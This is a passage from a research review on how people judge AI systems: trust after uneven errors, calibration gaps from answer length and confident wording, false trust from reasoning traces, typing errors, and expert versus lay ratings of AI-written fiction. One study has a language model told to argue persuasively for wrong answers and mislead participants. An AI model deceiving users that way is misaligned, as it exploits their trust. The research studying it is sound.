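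Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would reduce bids more, and that the gap would grow when there were several errors. The results supported neither prediction.

The experiment does not rule out a modest effect, however. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, but even two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. The margin of error on the comparison between easy and hard errors includes an effect of that size.

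There was also weak evidence that easy errors did matter. Before and after the experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Easy errors had a slightly worse effect on these ratings than hard ones, by 0.09 points (p = 0.036). However, the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, not the diagram tool.

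The other sign came from people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Among those who saw five errors, bids were clearly lower when the errors were on easy diagrams. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result held after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It also fits Dreyfuss and Raux's suggestion that people with the least evidence about AI project human difficulty onto it the most.

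#### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reactions to a tool's uneven abilities depend on alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well the tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer examples. But a tool that behaves unexpectedly can still be clear if its pattern is easy to notice.

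The pattern in the diagram tool's errors was easy to notice because participants saw the diagrams in rising or falling order of difficulty, which grouped the errors at one end. It is odd for a tool to fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones, but someone who notices this knows when to use the tool, and should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Someone who saw the tool fail on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Their average bids could then be the same even though they had learned opposite lessons.

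This explanation is plausible but untested, because both error patterns were about equally clear. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which the errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than an unexpected pattern does.

#### Why earlier experiments found an effect

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found that errors on easy items make a system seem less accurate. Their participants read 30 sentences by shoppers describing either a jacket or a laptop, each labelled as being about one or the other. A sentence that mentioned pockets and a hood was easy to classify, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" was impossible to classify. Eight of the 30 labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was always 73%. Participants estimated it at 66%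 when the wrong labels were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

But nobody told these participants which labels were wrong. They agreed with only 21% of the labels on the ten easy sentences when eight of those labels were wrong, but with 67% of the labels on the ten impossible sentences when eight of those were wrong. Much of the difference in perceived accuracy may therefore come from people missing errors on the impossible sentences, rather than reacting more harshly to errors on the easy ones. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the error rate, so missed errors could not have had this effect.

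Participants knew whether each answer was right in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths work, so unnoticed errors cannot explain those results. But they had only one result, so they had to rely on assumptions. People who have seen ten results and a summary have less need to. The parenting chatbot's absurd answers followed no pattern that a parent could easily learn, so clarity was low. Easy errors may also affect what people say they believe more than what they will pay, as the ratings in the diagram experiment weakly suggest.

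### Assistants that are consistently wrong

During the learning phase of the diagram experiment, participants always found out whether the tool had succeeded. Chatbot users often do not, because they tend to ask about things they do not already know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to see how much this matters.

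Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that students got about half right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The experimenters assigned it an answer to each question and instructed it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible.

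In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Feedback on the right answer | Participant's confidence in their own final answer | Followed helpful | Followed mixed | Followed unhelpful |
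|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (Experiment 1) | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No (Experiment 2) | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Yes (Experiment 3) | High | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| No (Experiment 3) | High | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the helpful assistant than on the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the unhelpful assistant's apparent advantage in the last row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the stronger test because the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

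In that experiment, participants had already answered the final question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who followed it after seeing it get four questions right therefore gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. Trusting an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but four successes are weak evidence about a fifth question if the adviser's abilities are uneven. Seeing the assistant fail did not fully protect people from following it. When participants were unsure of their own answer, 61% still followed an assistant that they had just seen get four questions wrong.

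#### Whether trust is lost or gained

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on an assistant more as they saw it perform well. In the first experiment, which gave participants feedback, the share who gave in to the mixed assistant when it disagreed with them fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. The share fell from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful assistant.

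The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, the helpful version of GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a reliable increase.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because trust did grow where it wasn't already near its maximum. In the third experiment, 67% of confident participants followed the helpful assistant when they got feedback, compared with 38% without it, so feedback seems to have raised reliance on a good assistant about as much as it lowered reliance on a bad one. In the fourth experiment, the first conversations included more true claims than the last ones, which made the starting level look higher. With this corrected, reliance on GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). The finding that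 people mostly lose trust holds best for questions they are unsure about, where nearly everyone follows the assistant from the start.

#### Noticing errors without drawing the lesson

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. In the second experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they were just as likely to follow it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

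The quality of the argument probably contributed. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. On the final question, 17% of them followed it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the fourth experiment, human advisers with a perfect record persuaded only slightly more participants than those with a mixed record (51% against 45%). The human advisers often knew little about the question, so a poor explanation may have undermined a correct answer, whereas a language model can give a convincing explanation for either answer.

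Participants were also bad at working out why an assistant kept failing. Those who got feedback on the unhelpful assistant thought it was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. The model could have answered the questions correctly if asked to. Users may find it hard to distinguish a model that deliberately argues for wrong answers from one that does not know the right ones, so they cannot safely infer a lack of ability from repeated failures.

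The experiments probably make calibration without feedback look harder than it usually is. Participants had been confidently wrong on about half of the questions in the early conversations, so they could not judge the assistant by whether it agreed with them. Earlier studies that allowed such clues found that people can sometimes recognise good advice without feedback. Participants also earned nothing for being right and held only five short conversations in a single session. A regular user has more chances to notice a model's mistakes, at least on subjects they know well.

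### What corrects a first impression

Users can notice surface flaws without checking the output. Anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong to recommend walking to a car wash, but an error in a hard physics problem stays hidden unless someone checks the answer. Users who rely only on what they notice will therefore learn mostly about how the model does on easy tasks. They may underrate a model because of its visible slips and still follow its bad advice on questions they cannot check. To correct both mistakes, they need feedback on hard tasks, for example by giving the model problems whose answers they already know or by running the code it writes.

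People also need to use that feedback to learn where the model fails, not just how often. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a third of the people who worked with "Morgan" ended up overusing it, even though labels marked the easy and hard problems. Most users have no such labels. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, small changes in phrasing, context length or formatting can turn a model's success into failure in ways that are hard to predict. A user who sees the model answer one version of a question may then learn little about how it will handle the next.

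Developers could help by finding the pattern and publishing it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring each model's uneven abilities and describing them in a "jaggedness profile". Such a profile could spare users much of the trial and error, provided that it covers the tasks they care about and they take it into account. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing part of this by telling some participants about a tool's error pattern and comparing their reliance on the tool with that of people who have to work out the pattern for themselves.

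## Answer length, wording and typing errors in user studies

A user who cannot check an answer can judge it only by its text. A model can give the same answer briefly or at length, firmly or hesitantly, and with or without typing errors. Several research teams have varied these features to see how much readers rely on them when judging the answer or the system.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

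Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the option it picks is its confidence, which users usually don't see. In the paper's illustration, the right answer is A, but a model picks C with a confidence of 46% and writes an explanation. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%.

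The calibration gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence match the model's actual accuracy. To measure it, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = weighted average of |confidence − share right| over all bands

Each band's weight is its share of the answers. Suppose a reader gives 90% confidence to ten answers, six of which are right, and 50% to ten others, five of which are right. The error is 30 points in the first band and zero in the second, so the weighted average is 15 points.

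The discrimination gap concerns the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A reader can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. For example, someone who gives 55% to every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their scores don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

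In the first experiment, 122 US adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Two groups saw questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o. The experiment used 350 MMLU questions for each of the first two models and 336 trivia questions.

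| Model | Answers right | Right answer ranked above wrong one, by the model's confidence | Right answer ranked above wrong one, by readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 78% | 59% |

The models' confidence was a fair guide to which answers were right, but readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the benchmark questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

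Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, so the set had more low-confidence questions than a random sample would have. Readers who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for the discrimination gap, because readers can rank answers without estimating the overall success rate well.

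### Longer and more confident explanations

For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, covering three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure and not sure of the answer) at three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Another 179 people took part.

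Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a reliable difference.

In this experiment, the extra reasons in longer explanations made wrong answers more believable as well as right ones. Length was not purely cosmetic, since a reader might sensibly count coherent reasons in an answer's favour.

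Wording also affected readers' estimates, which were highest after "I am sure" and lowest after "I am not sure" for all three models. The experimenters assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so a hesitant tone lowered confidence in correct answers too. This is good evidence that the surface of an answer can make people underrate it, although hesitation is a flaw only when it is unwarranted.

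Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used only the cases from their existing data where the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In those cases, readers' calibration error was much smaller than with ordinary explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the benchmark questions did not improve. Across the experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could use honest wording to tell which answers to doubt, but they did not know enough to find better ones.

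#### Other evidence on length

Results from other studies are less consistent. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers so that they no longer followed from the reasoning above them. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. These differences may not be due to length, because the researchers did not write the same answer at different lengths. With only seven wrong answers, the medium ones may have contained errors that were easier to spot.

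In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how persuasive they were. The researchers again did not set length directly, and the main difference in length between conditions was only 21 words, much less than between the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues compared.

In *The paradox of information abundance* (2025), people found ChatGPT's detailed answers to how-to questions more trustworthy and informative than Google's concise ones, but they did better on a surprise test after reading Google's. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. The answers in both studies differed in content as well as length, so neither study isolates the effect of length.

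### Which explanations make wrong answers convincing

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared different kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough science and maths to follow problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam but usually not enough to solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

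One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, either arguing for the answer or giving arguments on both sides.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
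|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The third column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. It was highest for people who read an argument for the answer and lowest for people who read both sides. The last column gives the paper's measure of "false trust".

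Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures do not support this very well. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. The group with no explanation did worst on the paper's own measure of false trust.

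Each group also made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The largest difference was 11 points, so the advantage of two-sided explanations is promising but not established. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, supports the general worry about explanations. It found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

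Participants also said whether each reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The paper's figures imply that the model was right 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. An unhelpful trace may therefore have been a slight sign of a wrong answer, but acceptance fell almost five times as much as accuracy did. However, participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

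### Whether wordiness now lowers ratings

If longer answers seem more reliable, developers have a reason to make models wordy. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models become wordy when they learn from human ratings, because raters tend to prefer detailed answers. But readers could tire of long answers and rate them lower.

Some researchers already treat excess length as a fault. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark for unnecessary length. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (2025) coins the phrase "artificial verbosity syndrome" for answers that sound authoritative without serving the user. Neither the benchmark nor the phrase shows how ordinary readers' ratings have changed.

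*Shorter and Simpler* studied 194 people who asked Google's Gemini about health, some of whom could make its answers shorter or longer. Having these options gave people a greater sense of control, and those who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied. This supports letting users choose the length, but it does not show that they rate long answers lower.

None of these studies followed the same readers over time, so there is no good evidence yet that people are tiring of wordy answers. Accuracy is a better reason to be wary of them. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that models' wordier answers were often less accurate, and that wordiness was associated with signs of uncertainty in the model. Where that holds, this surface flaw is a sign that an answer may be wrong, and readers who find long answers more convincing are drawing the wrong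 conclusion.

### Typing errors

A misspelt word rarely changes an answer's meaning, so typing errors are closer to a purely cosmetic flaw than length is. In a 2021 experiment, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues had 228 people book an electric bike through a German-language chatbot (*Is Making Mistakes Human?*). Half used a plain chatbot, and half used one with a name, emoticons and a friendlier manner. In each group, some people saw typing errors such as "Heloo" throughout the conversation.

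| Chatbot | Humanness, no errors | Humanness, with errors | Service quality, no errors | Service quality, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.33 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Human-like | 6.50 | 5.76 | 5.41 | 5.02 |

Human-style errors made the chatbot seem less human (p = 0.007), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Ratings of service quality also fell by about 0.3 points on average, but this could have been due to chance. The human-like design raised these ratings by about 1.1 points. In written comments, participants blamed the developer for the errors, and one called them "a sign of unprofessionalism".

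It is hard to say whether the errors made the chatbot seem less able, because both scales also measured other qualities. The humanness scale included an item on whether the chatbot seemed competent, but others on whether it seemed human-like and conscientious. The service scale combined knowledge and reliability with politeness and visual appeal.

*Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports a series of studies with 3,399 participants. In one, 518 people chatted with an agent that made two typing errors and corrected them, made the same errors without correcting them, or made none. The agent seemed more human only when it corrected its errors, scoring 4.07 out of 7 for humanness, compared with 3.50 when it left them uncorrected and 3.45 when it made none.

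Corrected errors sometimes also made an agent seem more useful. Participants rated how likely the agent was to understand them and solve their problem. In one study, people who saw a screenshot of a single greeting rated the agent 5.12 if it had corrected an error and 4.02 if it had made none. In another, where some participants knew that the agent was a chatbot, the scores were 4.59 and 4.10. In a live chat there was no reliable difference. Participants in a pilot study, however, predicted that customers would be much less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected errors.

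Uncorrected errors lowered perceived humanness in the German experiment but not in the later one. The number of errors may explain the difference, since the bike chatbot kept making them while the other agent made two. Many people may also have missed those two, since 66 of the 173 participants who saw uncorrected errors failed a question about what the errors were. *Beyond Words* (2025) reports that most earlier chatbot studies found that errors lowered perceived humanness, as the German experiment did.

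The effect on trust may be small in ordinary text too. When Critchley and colleagues asked 100 people to rate short passages about multiple sclerosis, spelling errors made only a marginal difference to how trustworthy the passages seemed.

Experimenters have to add these errors deliberately, because current models seldom misspell words. In the online chats that *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) analysed, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as AI agents did, so correct spelling can suggest that a writer is an AI. This may be changing how readers interpret typing errors. In *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*, Hindi (2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, an expert in online communication, as saying that a typo may now suggest that the writer cared enough to write the text personally. Readers who think this way may infer from an error that the author is human before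 they infer that the author is weak.

### Little evidence about capability

There is very little evidence that purely cosmetic defects lower people's estimates of what an AI can do. Steyvers and Palod and their colleagues asked whether a particular answer was right, which measures performance, not capability. The studies of typing errors mostly measured humanness, helpfulness and service quality. Bluvstein and colleagues also asked about general competence, and report that people did not treat typing errors as a sign of it.

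The clearest evidence that errors lower ratings comes from studies of people. Bluvstein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers rated people who made spelling and grammatical errors as less competent, and one in which they rated a communicator who made typing errors as less intelligent. It would not be surprising if readers judged AI systems the same way, but these newer experiments do not show that they do.

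Surface flaws may affect estimates of a model's ability because people find it hard to judge one quality of an answer separately from another. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. They often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou and Gallagher, 2025) varied the speed at which an AI writing tool displayed its text to 297 people. Speed was linked to how trustworthy the tool seemed and how good people thought the writing was. If display speed can affect how good a text seems, a broken table or a stock phrase might well affect how capable the model seems.

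Serious errors do not always reduce users' trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users how hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, had affected their trust in language models. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These figures are self-reported, and about a third of the users had not knowingly experienced a hallucination. Still, if false statements do not reduce many users' trust, a few misspellings are unlikely to reduce it much.

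Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing people the same correct answers in a clean version and a messy one, then asking how likely the model is to solve a harder problem. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for the same kind of estimate after showing people failures on easy maths. The messy version should contain faults that current models produce, such as broken formatting and repetitive phrasing, which readers may find much more typical of a machine than a misspelt greeting.

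## Literary experts and lay readers judging AI fiction

Style is harder to set aside in fiction than in an answer about physics because it is much of what readers of fiction judge. Researchers have also come closest in fiction to showing people the same model with and without its usual tells. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors, then had readers choose between the results without knowing who wrote which. Experts usually chose the human text when the models had only a prompt to work from, but usually chose the AI text after the researchers trained a model on an author's books.

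### Imitating fifty authors

Nearly all of the 28 human writers were students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing at American universities. The researchers and five doctoral students in English chose 50 authors with distinctive styles, such as Virginia Woolf and Haruki Murakami, and prepared an assignment for each. Each assignment contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of another passage. The writer had to produce that passage, in 200 to 450 words, as the author might have written it. Three writers imitated each author. They received $75 per passage and had no time limit.

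The researchers prompted three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with the same assignments. They also tried fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage used in the assignment out of the training data.

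The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay readers were 131 college-educated people recruited online. For quality comparisons, judges chose the better-written text. For fidelity comparisons, they saw the author's original passage and chose the text closer to its style. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's majority choice was its verdict.

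### The experts change sides

| Share of pairs in which the human text won | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, against prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Quality, against fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fidelity, against prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fidelity, against fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

On quality, the experts went from choosing the human text in 82.7% of pairs to choosing the AI text in 62.2%. The gap between experts and lay readers shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7.

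The claim in the paper's abstract that lay readers "consistently preferred AI writing" is true only of fine-tuned AI. When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, they chose its text in 56% of pairs for quality and 47% for fidelity. With 150 pairs, chance could explain why both figures differ from an even split.

A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, now includes 516 lay readers and counts individual judgments instead of majority votes. Experts chose the AI text for quality 27% of the time when the models were only prompted and 58% of the time after fine-tuning. For lay readers, the figures were 57% and 70%. Experts thus came to favor the AI text after fine-tuning, though less often than lay readers did. The gap between the two groups fell from 30 points to 12, and the remaining difference is very unlikely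 to be due to chance.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Experts judging fidelity chose the fine-tuned text 74.1% of the time, or about 2.9 times for every time they chose the human one. The paper calls this an 8-fold preference, because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text:

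(0.741 / 0.259) / (0.259 / 0.741) ≈ 8.2

In a choice between two texts, the odds for one are the inverse of the odds for the other, so this calculation counts the same preference twice.

The prompted results also combine three models, while the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o. Experts chose prompted GPT-4o for quality 19% of the time and the fine-tuned version 58% of the time, a larger improvement than the three-model average suggests. Lay readers already chose prompted GPT-4o 62% of the time, and fine-tuning added only 8 points. Given the same prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o with the experts, who chose it 43% of the time, not clearly less often than they chose the human writers.

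### What each group noticed

Every judge had to explain each choice. Lay readers tended to reward text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One lay reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace was known for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79 for lay readers) and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the details revealed about a character, and whether the imagery served the theme.

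Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.41 on the quality of prompted texts and 0.67 on fine-tuned ones. The 516 lay readers scored 0.08 and 0.12, so their percentages average preferences that had little in common.

The experts' complaints about prompted AI were specific. One assignment was to imitate the essayist Roxane Gay on the contradictions of being a feminist. Gemini's narrator called herself "a walking paradox in pink" and "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". One expert listed five such phrases that all expressed the same idea and objected that the text had no concrete details or examples. The human writer put the narrator on a subway platform, where she notices a rat, and brought the rat back at the end as an image of freedom. All three experts chose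 the human text.

Another assignment called for a scene in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, in which a man drafts an email telling everyone he knows that he is gay. Prompted GPT-4o compared his subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three experts preferred the human version. The fine-tuned model wrote the scene in a sour, profane, very online voice, with the friends' replies amounting to a "turbocharged Like button". All three experts preferred this version to the same human version.

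The experts disliked comparisons that had nothing to do with the character and praised ones that sounded like him. They weren't objecting to ornate prose in general, since the fine-tuned version was at least as ornate as the prompted one.

### When the writers learned which texts were AI

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each had received 15 pairs in which the AI text had won. In ten, the AI text had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had chosen it over someone else's.

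Several writers said they had underestimated AI. One "didn't think that it had progressed to that level of sophistication", another had "never thought a machine would be capable of style", and a third had not expected AI to understand irony. These are judgments of what AI can do, which the experiments on wordiness and typing errors rarely measured. Ordinary chatbot prose seems to have shaped some of the low expectations. One writer felt able to recognise generic AI text by its lack of stylistic markers, but said these excerpts did not fit that pattern.

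Others explained the result without giving the model much credit. One reasoned that a system given a huge amount of an author's writing would naturally pick up the patterns. Another worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more original one.

The interviews are weak evidence of how far the writers had underestimated AI. Nobody had asked them for an estimate beforehand, and they were looking only at pairs that the AI had won, which would make almost any competitor look impressive.

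### Whether tells had hidden the model's ability

GPT-4o may have been able to write this well all along, with its clichés obscuring the ability. The small amount of extra training supports this. Tulathimutte's model was fine-tuned on only two books, and the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81. Two books are far too little to teach a model how to build a scene or keep up an ironic tone, so GPT-4o must already have had much of that skill.

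Besides removing tells, fine-tuning also taught the model about the author. The imitation of Junot Díaz, for example, used "fukú" and "las plagas", references that Chakrabarty and colleagues say the model learned from his books. An excerpt could win because it had lost its clichés, because it had gained material like this, or both.

The training sets ranged from 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), and their size made no detectable difference to how often readers chose the AI text. This is evidence against knowledge of the author being the main cause, because models trained on more of an author's work should then have done better. It is not decisive, because two books may be enough to learn an author's habits. The researchers also trained the models for four authors with many or long books on one pass through the text instead of three, so the amounts of training were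 more equal than the sizes suggest.

The judges who rated quality did not see the original passage, so they had no direct reason to reward resemblance to it. Among experts, GPT-4o still gained almost as much on quality (from 19% to 58%) as on fidelity (from 32% to 74%), so its prose must have improved in ways that did not depend on matching the original. However, a model that learns to write like a prize-winning novelist also learns to write well, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing tells.

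Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure that effect directly. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts and their human rivals, a higher Pangram score went with a lower chance that experts would choose the excerpt. The researchers then calculated how much of this link came from clichés, using the density of clichés in each excerpt:

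cliché density = 100 × words in clichés / all words

Cliché density accounted for 16% of the link before fine-tuning and about 1% after, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding two other measures of style raised the 16% to 25%, so the tells that the researchers measured leave three-quarters of the experts' aversion unexplained.

Even the 25% is hard to interpret. Pangram gave most human texts a score near 0 and most prompted AI texts a score near 1, so the score does little more than indicate whether a human or an AI wrote the excerpt. Experts may have disliked the AI texts for other reasons, such as thin characters, and the analysis would still show a link between their judgments and the score.

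The fine-tuned texts had a further advantage because the researchers had GPT-4o correct their grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical slips before the judging. They describe no such correction for the human texts, and one of the published examples still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing".

A better test would be to fine-tune a model on good fiction by other writers, then ask it to imitate the target author from the prompt alone. If experts still preferred its work, knowledge of the target author could not be the reason. The evidence so far supports only the claim that the prompted texts made GPT-4o look much less able than it was after a little further training. Nobody knows how much of the difference came from tells.

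### Training priorities and real defects

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's default style to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text-predicting model into a helpful and inoffensive assistant. They quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". A company has good reason to want this voice in a product that also answers tax questions and drafts condolence letters, and lay readers preferred GPT-4o's prompted fiction to that of trained writers more often than not. On this view, a cliché is better evidence of the developers' aims than of the model's limits. The profanity in the Tulathimutte imitation supports this, because it shows that the model can write in a voice it does not normally use.

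Unwanted style is still a real defect in a piece of writing. Someone who grades office work can try to judge a report's figures separately from its layout, but stale comparisons make a story worse. The default style was also hard to override, since clichés still appeared even though the prompts contained 20 examples and a description of the author's voice, far more than most users would supply. Anyone choosing a tool for writing fiction in 2024 would have been right to count this against the prompted models.

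In fiction, a tell can be both a surface flaw and a substantive error. The experts who marked down the spaghetti comparison judged the text fairly, and would have been wrong only if they had concluded that the model could do no better.

The experiment also used excerpts of up to 450 words, which cannot test plot or the development of a character over a whole book. The human competitors were early-career writers paid to imitate someone else, and they might have written better in their own voices. The models are now long out of date, and a more recent test found a more even split than the fine-tuning results might suggest. In a blind quiz that the New York Times ran in March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

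### How well people recognise AI text

A comparison is blind only if the judges cannot tell who wrote what. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that some people can tell very reliably. They hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles, half written by journalists and half generated by AI models from the same headlines. Five of the freelancers often used AI for writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though they received no training or feedback.

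Four other people, who seldom or never used AI for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is little better than guessing. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users (4.0 versus 4.4 on a five-point scale).

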